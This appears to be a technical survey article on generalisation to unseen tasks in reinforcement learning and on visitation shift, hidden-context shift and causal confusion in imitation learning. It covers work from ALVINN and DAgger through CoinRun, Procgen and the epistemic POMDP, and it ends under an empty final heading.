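# Generalisation to unseen tasks in reinforcement learning, and hidden confounders in imitation learning

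## Tasks, contexts and shifts between training and use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In imitation learning, the agent learns without rewards, from recordings of an expert, often a human, who already does the task well. Both methods produce a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. With either method, the policy can do well on the cases it was trained on and badly on others, because something that coincided with the right action in the training data no longer does.

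Two lines of research deal with failures of this kind. One studies agents that train on a limited set of tasks and then face new ones. The other studies imitators whose expert knew something that is missing from the recordings.

### States, rewards and policies

At each step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The standard model of this interaction is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run, from a starting state to an end state or a time limit.

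The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching the reward sooner. We can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

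Many algorithms work by estimating Q-values. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in the next state. The recursion lets an algorithm update its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, which is called bootstrapping. An error in the next state's estimate therefore passes into the current one.

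An on-policy algorithm needs experience generated by its current policy, while an off-policy algorithm can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains the difference by distinguishing the behaviour policy, which selects the actions, from the target policy, which the algorithm is learning. In Q-learning, an off-policy method, the agent may explore by taking a random action, but the update uses the value of the best next action rather than that of an inferior one chosen through exploration.

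### Contexts

An ordinary MDP describes a single decision problem. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) wanted to model a family of them. Their main example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location and device. Another was the blood sugar of diabetes patients, which depends heavily on age and gender. None of these variables changes during a visit or a series of measurements.

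A contextual MDP has a set of contexts $C$ and a function that assigns an MDP to each context $c$. These MDPs share the same states and actions, but each may have its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. The environment draws a context at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Here, a task is the decision problem that one context defines.

The visitor's age could be added to the state, but because age never changes within an episode, the enlarged MDP would split into parts with no transitions between them. Hallak and colleagues considered separate models more compact. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does write the state as a pair of underlying state and context, and requires the context to stay constant within an episode. It also lets the context affect what the agent observes,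 for instance through the weather and lighting a self-driving car encounters.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a small gridworld called Four Rooms, in which walls divide a square grid into four rooms joined by single-cell doorways. The agent has to walk to a goal cell. At the start of each episode, the environment samples the agent's starting position and orientation, the goal cell and the positions of the doorways. Together these are the context, and a different combination is a different task. Moving up from a given cell may be the right move in one task and run into a wall in another.

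In this version the agent receives an image of the whole grid, so it can see the goal and the doorways. The image doesn't show where the agent started, but no later decision depends on that. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar grid of 15 by 15 cells, with a goal worth +1 and a mine worth −1. There the state is only the agent's row and column, and the goal, mine and walls all belong to the context. A recording of only an expert's states and actions in that grid would therefore contain its positions and moves, but not the locations of the goal, mine and walls.

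The definition of a contextual MDP does not specify who observes the context. Hallak and colleagues focused on contexts hidden from the learner. Tennenholtz and colleagues study a setting where the expert knew the context, the dataset omits it, and the learner can observe it once it acts in the environment.

### Testing on new tasks

Zero-shot policy transfer is the standard test of whether a policy works beyond its training tasks. As Kirk and colleagues define it, the agent interacts with tasks from a set of training contexts for a fixed number of steps, and one then measures its expected return on tasks from a set of test contexts. No further training on the test tasks is allowed, but the policy may still use its memory of the current episode to adapt a little.

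Their running example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated from random seeds. The usual protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps and test it on the full range of levels. Weltevrede and colleagues keep the training and test contexts strictly apart, though both come from the same distribution. In Four Rooms they train on 200 contexts and test on 200 others, chosen so that the agent could not have reached their starting states during training, whatever it did.

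Researchers also often report the generalisation gap, the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks. A small gap can be misleading because a policy that acts at random scores about equally badly on both, so Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at test performance in specific settings. They also point out that it is easy to construct a contextual MDP in which nothing learned from the training tasks helps with new ones. Generalisation therefore always depends on some assumption, stated or not, about what the tasks have in common.

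The ban on further training exists because current deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) is often too unsafe, or needs too many trials, to learn on a real road or with real patients. A policy therefore has to be reasonably good when it is first deployed, even if its developers intend to keep training it afterwards.

### Learning from an expert

In imitation learning the reward function is unknown, and the learner has a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of states with the actions that the expert took in them. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats the job as ordinary supervised learning. In the form that *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives it, the method picks the policy parameters $\theta$ that solve

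$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log f_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

That is, it searches for the policy $f_\theta$ under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. The clone doesn't need to act in the environment while it trains.

One can also ask for something broader, namely that the learner spend its time in the same places as the expert. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) states the goal of imitation this way, as closeness between the states that the two policies visit. This needs a measure of where a policy spends its time. The state-action distribution provides one:

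$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\right]$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ after $t$ steps. $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If the interaction stopped after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, $d^\pi(s,a)$ would be the probability that the last pair was $(s,a)$.

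With contexts, each context $c$ has a distribution of its own, $d^\pi(s,a|c)$. Suppose the contexts occur with probabilities $\rho(c)$. Then the overall distribution is the average

$$d^\pi_\rho(s,a) = \sum_c \rho(c)\, d^\pi(s,a|c)$$

If the dataset doesn't record contexts, the pooled state-action pairs reveal this average and nothing more, however many of them there are. (Whole episodes can hold further clues when the context affects how one state follows another.)

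An example from Tennenholtz and colleagues shows what information the averaging removes. An agent starts in state A and moves to either B or C, where it stays. The reward is at B in context 1 and at C in context 2, and the expert, who knows the context, always goes to the state with the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equally common contexts, the shares in the expert's data are 0.45 for B, 0.45 for C, and 0.05 for each of the two moves out of A. If context 1 makes up 80% of episodes, the shares become 0.72 for B, 0.18 for C, and 0.08 and 0.02 for the moves to B and C. The expert's policy is the same in both datasets and only the mix of contexts differs, but a learner that sees neither the contexts nor their frequencies cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from the expert's choices and how much from the mix.

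### Visitation shift, hidden-context shift and confounding

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a policy trains on and the inputs it gets in use. It has more than one cause, and researchers don't always distinguish it from confounding, a different problem.

Visitation shift is covariate shift that the learner causes by its own actions. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a car that learns from a human driver to stop at a yellow light. The driver watches the light and the pedestrians. But a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, and the car learns to rely on it. If the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input, so it brakes again. It soon reaches situations that rarely occur in the driver's recordings.

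Confounding can arise without such a loop, when the data omit a variable that influenced both the expert's actions and the outcomes. For example, a nurse helping patients into their sleeves may go slowly with those who have told her that their shoulder hurts. A recording of arm positions and hand movements omits the pain, which affects both her speed and whether the patient ends up comfortable. Tennenholtz and colleagues list several reasons for such gaps, including privacy rules, features that engineers add to a system only later, and incomplete records of what the expert knew.

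Suppose the recordings come from a ward where few patients are in pain, and a robot trained on them goes to work in a ward where most are. This is hidden-context shift, a difference between training and use in how often each context occurs, when the demonstrations don't record the context. The difference is already present with the first patient, before the robot moves, so the robot's actions don't cause it.

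Confounding can exist without any shift. In the three-state example with equally common contexts, a clone that receives only the state will go from A to B half the time and to C half the time, so it will be wrong in half of all episodes even if the mix of contexts is the same in use as in training. Letting the clone observe the context in use isn't enough to fix this, because a policy that always picks the wrong side fits the pooled data as well as the expert's policy does. Tennenholtz and colleagues use the term "ambiguity set" for policies that the data can't distinguish in this way.

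Shift can also occur without confounding, as it does with the braking car. Spencer and colleagues use a criterion from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, under which a state $s$ and an action $a$ are unconfounded when $P(a|\mathrm{do}(s)) = P(a|s)$. Here $\mathrm{do}(s)$ means that an experimenter sets the state instead of observing it. Earlier researchers had blamed this kind of failure on a causal confound. Spencer and colleagues reply that the data in those experiments contained every relevant variable, including previous actions, so there was no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation, cloning would recover the expert's policy. They agree, however, that an unobserved confounder hurts performance even with infinite data.

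A variant of the nurse example gives a second case of shift without confounding. If the nurse had handled all her patients alike, the move to another ward would still change which patients the robot meets, but her recordings would correctly show what she would do for any arm position they cover.

### Why the two questions belong together

A new task in Four Rooms can be difficult even when no variable is hidden and the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. The agent can see the goal and the doorways, but it struggles because it trained on few contexts and saw little of each one.

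Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with a cross-shaped grid that has the goal in the centre. Each of four training tasks has its own background colour and starts the agent at a different end of the cross. Once an agent has solved all four tasks and stopped exploring, it visits only the states on its best routes, where each colour goes with exactly one action. It can therefore score perfectly by choosing its actions by colour alone. An agent trained with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, learned all four tasks perfectly but failed when the background was white. Within each task, the agent could also have moved to the other ends of the cross. If it had trained on all of those states, every colour would have appeared with every action, and colour would no longer have predicted the action.

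The nurse's recordings also contain a link between context and action that can fail later. For a given arm position, how often she moves slowly depends on how many of her patients were in pain, and that number may be quite different in another ward. The link is misleading here because the data omit what the expert knew, whereas in the grid it is misleading because the policy visits few states.

These problems need different remedies. An agent can collect states from the training tasks that would break the link between colour and action. More recordings of the same nurse, however, would only give a more exact estimate of the same average. The robot needs either something the recordings don't contain, such as a reward signal from its own patients, or a way to work out from the recordings who was in pain.

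## 1989 to 2021: why imitators fail in states the expert seldom visited

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Visitation shift was already a problem for one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1989), trained a small network to keep a modified Chevrolet van on the road. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and its output was one of 45 steering directions. It trained on 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with the correct direction. On new artificial images, its output was within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of campus.

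Pomerleau next wanted to train the network on real images while a person drove. He expected that examples of accurate driving wouldn't be enough, because the network also had to learn how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake. Someone who drives well rarely strays, so the recordings would contain few corrections.

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) addressed this by generating the missing examples. Software made 14 shifted copies of each camera image, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be off centre. It then adjusted the driver's steering direction in each copy to bring the van back. After watching a person drive for about five minutes, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. This works because simple geometry gives the right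 steering for a shifted image, but most tasks have no such formula for what the expert would have done.

The 1989 network also had an input that it could copy. One output unit indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the network received that unit's output as an input for the next image. The correct output seldom changes between images, so copying the previous one would have been right nearly every time. Pomerleau put random values into this input early in training so that the network first had to learn to detect the road's relative brightness from the image.

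### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much an imitator's errors can cost. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average rate at which the clone $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, measured in the states that the expert visits. The bound, as it appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

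$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see where the square comes from, take a deterministic expert and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the clone's error rate at step $t$ of the expert's runs, so that $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T = T\varepsilon$. Until its first error, the clone does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets the same states. The chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the clone may be in states that the recordings don't cover, and nothing limits its error rate there. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds up to at most $T$. Hence

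$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this bound comes to 100, which is the highest cost any policy could have, so it guarantees nothing. A clone can reach the bound if it always errs at the first step, never errs at any other step of the expert's runs, and can't undo that first error. Its average error rate on the expert's runs is 1%, but it incurs a cost at all 100 steps of its own run.

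Suppose instead that the clone has a 1% chance of an error at every step and never recovers from one. The expected loss is then the sum of $1 - 0.99^t$ over the 100 steps, or about 37. If each error added loss only at the step where it happened, the expected loss would be 1.

An occasional lucky return to the right path doesn't help much. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when given its own predictions instead.

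### DAgger

Pomerleau generated recoveries in software. Ross and colleagues proposed to ask the expert for them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert states which action it would have taken in each of those states.
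4. The learner adds these new pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In step 2, the expert may also take over at randomly chosen time steps, less often each round. Without this help, the poor early policies can spend much of their time in states that later policies will never reach.

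The benefit comes from measuring the error in the states that the learner itself visits. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for that error rate, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof considers runs in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the expected cost only if the learner errs at that step, and then by at most $u$. Moving from full expert control to full learner control takes $T$ such changes, which together add at most $uT\varepsilon$.

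For DAgger itself, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on the data from all $N$ rounds, and the bound gains a constant term. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the analysis assumes a suitably convex training loss. DAgger can't help much if no policy the learner can represent copies the expert well in all the states in that data.

The recoverability condition requires $u$ to be small. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, $u$ stays small however long the task is. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the main term is 1 for $u = 1$ and 5 for $u = 5$. If a single mistake can send a car over a cliff, where even the expert's actions can't save it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the term can reach 100 again.

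Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. Behavioural cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because most of those laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the data contained no example of getting out. DAgger's learner got into the same position during training, received the right action for it, and eventually travelled about 3,000 units on average, on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

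### When cloning avoids the penalty

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the usual analysis had been too pessimistic about how fast that error falls as recordings accumulate. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the ordinary method of making the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

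Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's own, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$. With $n$ recorded episodes, the clone's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. The standard analysis gave $T^2$.

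The proof counts errors by episode instead of by step. Let $\rho$ be the probability that clone and expert disagree at least once during an episode. The clone loses at most $R$ in an episode with a disagreement and nothing in any other, so its expected loss is at most $R\rho$. Clone and expert produce the same states up to their first disagreement, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is in control, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss gives an upper bound on $\rho$ proportional to $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the episodes are.

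This is consistent with the 2010 result. The older bound is $T$ times the expected number of disagreements in one of the expert's episodes, $T\varepsilon$, and it still holds for any given $\varepsilon$. The newer analysis shows that the chance of any disagreement in an episode need not grow with the episode's length.

If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ may increase with $T$, and the quadratic growth then returns when every step carries a reward. Querying the expert can still help there, provided mistakes are recoverable. But most practical systems use the same parameters at every step, and Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert brings no general improvement for such systems. They construct a problem with two states and two actions where every algorithm, including those that query the expert, loses reward proportional to $T/n$, even though a single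 mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1. When the expert acts partly at random, the number of episodes needed can grow with $T^2$ for both cloning and DAgger.

In experiments on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's normalised loss didn't increase with the length of the task. So visitation shift alone doesn't necessarily make cloning fail. The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the learner's set of policies includes the expert's. It fails, for example, if the expert relied on context hidden from the learner.

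A bound in terms of $\rho$ is also useless when actions are continuous. A clone that outputs a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree, so the chance of at least one disagreement per episode is close to 1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same objection more formally. It argues that the distances between policies used by Foster and colleagues are infeasible to estimate in continuous control, even for deterministic policies.

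*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a better proof wouldn't remove the problem, even in tasks that look harmless, where the expert is smooth and deterministic and the dynamics are stable, meaning that the effects of small disturbances die out. For any algorithm that returns a policy with a smooth average action and simple noise around it, the error in use can still be exponentially larger in $T$ than the smallest error achievable on the expert's states. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns without interaction can avoid exponential growth.

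These are worst cases. Walker2d also has continuous actions but showed no such growth. Where growth does occur, a better training procedure on the same recordings won't prevent it. *Action Chunking* therefore proposes changing what the policy outputs or how the demonstrations are collected. The first method, action chunking, has the policy predict several actions at once and carry them out without observing the states in between. The second, exploratory data collection, gathers demonstrations from a wider range of states than the expert would normally visit.

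### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitator more information about the situation can make it perform worse. In the paper's thought experiment, two identical networks learn to copy a human driver from images. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the first drives badly because it learns to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause.

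They tested this in five environments:

- MountainCar, a simple task of driving up a hill
- Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot
- the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown

In the "confounded" version, the learner received the expert's previous action as an extra input. In MountainCar and Hopper this was a number at an unknown position among the state variables, and in the games it was a symbol drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game images had no symbol. The demonstrations and network architectures were the same in both versions.

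All the policies reached almost zero error on expert data held out from training. In use, however, the confounded policies either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others or never earned it. In Pong, the confounded policy played worse even though its error on the held-out data was lower.

de Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from a driving experiment in the video game GTA V by Wang and colleagues (2019). One policy received the car's recent path in addition to the current overhead image, and the other didn't.

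| Measure | With path history | Without path history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history predicted the recordings better but had nearly twice as many collisions, so a developer who chose between the two by their error on recorded data would have picked the worse driving policy.

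### Finding the true causes by experiment

de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs actually cause the expert's actions. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible subsets of causes. Training a separate policy for each would be impractical, so they train one network on inputs with a random subset masked out, and they also tell the network which inputs are masked. This single network then contains a policy for every subset.

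The learner can then pick a subset of inputs in one of two ways. In the first, it samples a subset, plays a whole episode with the matching policy and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and the learner then samples promising subsets more often. In the second, the learner runs the policies to collect states, asks the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most, and favours the subsets whose policies match the expert's answers. For the Atari games, a separate network first compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which are meant to represent separate features of the scene.

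On MountainCar and Hopper, playing episodes identified the correct causes and brought the reward close to that of the original version within tens of episodes. GAIL, a method that trains the learner until its trajectories resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. The expert-query version also needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, querying the expert was ineffective. Playing episodes improved performance in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a learner that had the original images in the same compressed form.

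The method depends on each input representing one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the reward after 30 episodes was −145 instead of −137, and the reward after 20 expert queries was −165 instead of −140. The method also needs either rewards or an expert who answers queries, neither of which is available in plain imitation learning.

They checked whether the recordings alone could reveal the causes. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the current one, while the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the strength of the association doesn't distinguish the true causes from the previous action. A standard causal test measures how much information each input adds about the current action once the previous state and action are known. None of the three added more than 0.03 bits, because the previous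 state and action determine the new state. The test would therefore have found no causes of the expert's actions among the inputs.

The word "confounded" can mislead here, because the learner observes the nuisance variable, which is the previous action. It has an extra input, unlike the robot trained on the nurse's recordings, which lacks one. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the task as masking observed confounders. Its method identifies which inputs to mask by choosing the system's starting state, without rewards or expert queries. The paper demonstrates this on two simple control systems.

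The 2019 evidence is also limited, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out, because de Haan and colleagues added the nuisance variable to simplified environments themselves. The 2020 paper instead studies imitators that receive several past observations, from which a network can infer the previous action even though nobody has deliberately added it.

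### The three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues accept that such failures happen but reject the causal explanation. They think the failures start with an ordinary prediction error, which remains because the data are limited or the model can't represent the expert's policy. Feedback then multiplies that error, as in the car that keeps braking after one mistake. They therefore propose measuring the resulting shift and correcting for it.

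They repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results for cloning. Using stronger optimisation and different models, they obtained reasonable results. On seven common control benchmarks with 25 expert episodes each, cloning nearly always came within the expert's margin of error. For example, it scored 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 4,487. Its weakest result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 and the expert scored 4,186.

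These results support the view that many of the failures came from weak training. The 2019 experiments partly fit it too, since more demonstrations closed the gap in some of them. But Spencer and colleagues' argument requires data that cover every situation, and such data are hard to get. A driver's recordings have to include moments when the brake light doesn't match the need to brake, and those moments are brief. Until a dataset contains enough of them, the distinction between causal confusion and a shortage of data matters little to the person in the car.

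Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited data and ask whether the learner's class of policies can represent the expert's policy, and whether the expert visits every state that the learner will visit.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Behavioural cloning with enough data |
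| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | An expert who answers queries |

For the Goldilocks regime, let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any state. With $\varepsilon$ measured on the expert's states, cloning then costs at most

$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

more than the expert. With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $u = 1$ and $C = 5$, the bound is 5. If the learner spends much of its time in states that the expert reached only once in a thousand episodes, $C$ may be so large that the bound returns to 100.

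A simulator can remove the factor $C$. Spencer and colleagues' algorithm, ALICE, runs the current policy in the simulator to see which states it reaches. It then weights each recorded example by how often the learner visits that state divided by how often the expert does, retrains the policy on the weighted examples, and repeats the process. A model that can't copy the expert everywhere therefore becomes most accurate in the states it will visit. The performance gap between the learner and the expert is then at most $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the weighted training error and $\gamma$ is the error in estimating the ratio. This bound grows linearly with $T$, as DAgger's does, but ALICE requires no new labels from the expert, which people often can't give reliably while someone or something else is steering.

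Another version trains the learner to reach next states that resemble the expert's. It doesn't require a bounded ratio, but the learner must be able to get back on course in a single step. The standard benchmarks couldn't show much of a gain from either version, because plain cloning already did so well on them.

A simulator can correct for differences in how often the expert and the learner visit states that both reach. But if the expert never visited a state, there is no recorded action there to weight more heavily. Weighting also can't restore a missing variable, such as the pain of the nurse's patients.

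## 2018 to 2023: agents that solve their training tasks and fail new ones

Unlike an imitator, which can learn only from the states in its expert's recordings, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data and can practise the same tasks millions of times. But in 2018 the most common benchmarks still trained and tested agents on the same game levels, so a high score could come from either general skill or memorising the levels.

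### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for telling the two apart. The agent's character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin gives a reward. A program builds each level from a random seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and keep some back for testing.

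They trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight of them had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. They ran the whole experiment with two image-processing networks, a simple one with three layers and a deeper one. These are the percentages of levels that the agents solved:

| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
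|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both agents solved nearly all their training levels but only two thirds of the new ones, and the deeper network did no better than the simple one. It had an advantage only with more varied levels. With 4,000 levels, the gap between its results on training and new levels was under 2 points, compared with about 12 for the simple network.

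The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a second game, the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes the gap was still 12 percentage points, and it didn't close until the agent had trained on 128,000.

Standard ways of discouraging memorisation in image classification also reduced the gap between training and test scores in CoinRun. These included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and covering parts of the input images with coloured rectangles. Making the agent's actions more random improved test scores more than any of these methods, although those agents trained for twice as long as most of the others. Cobbe and colleagues didn't establish why randomness helped, but it's possibly because random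 actions take the agent off its usual route, so it learns what to do in more places.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, which include CoinRun. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In the full test of generalisation, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The usual protocol uses 200 levels on an easier setting and needs about an eighth of the computing power.

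Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games the training score also rose once the number of levels passed a certain point, whereas in image classification a larger training set usually lowers it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, because an agent with more levels can learn skills on the easy ones that help with the hard ones.

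They also imitated older benchmarks by always starting the agent on the same first level and moving it to the next whenever it finished one. The agent became competent on the first several levels, but when the levels then came in a random order, it showed that it had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

To compare games, Procgen converts the raw return $R$ to a normalised score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

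Here $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best possible return, and $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained with its observations blanked out. In the easy version of Maze, these are 10 and 5. A policy without observations therefore finds the cheese in about half of the mazes, and a policy that succeeds in 80% of them has a normalised score of only 0.6.

### Uncertainty when nothing is hidden

Image classifiers also overfit, but the usual aim in training them is still to find the one best answer for each input. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this aim can itself be wrong in reinforcement learning.

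They describe a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which shows the right enclosure unambiguously. With enough practice the robot can read every training map perfectly, so a standard algorithm will teach it to rely on maps. It will misread some maps in new zoos, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

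The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the problem is fully observed. But the robot has seen too few maps to interpret a new one with certainty, so the location of the otters is effectively hidden from it.

Ghosh and colleagues express this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent could learn from its training tasks. Many versions $M$ of the full environment fit $\mathcal{D}$ and differ only in how the unseen contexts behave. Each version has some probability $P(M|\mathcal{D})$ of being the true one. In the "epistemic POMDP", every episode begins with a random draw of one version from this distribution. The agent then acts in that version and sees the ordinary state, but not which version it is in. ("Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.)

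Let $V_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in version $M$. If the agent's initial beliefs about the possible environments are right, its expected return in the real test is

$$V_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|\mathcal{D})}\left[V_M(\pi)\right]$$

The best policy for new tasks is therefore the one that does best on average over all the versions the agent can't rule out.

### A guessing game

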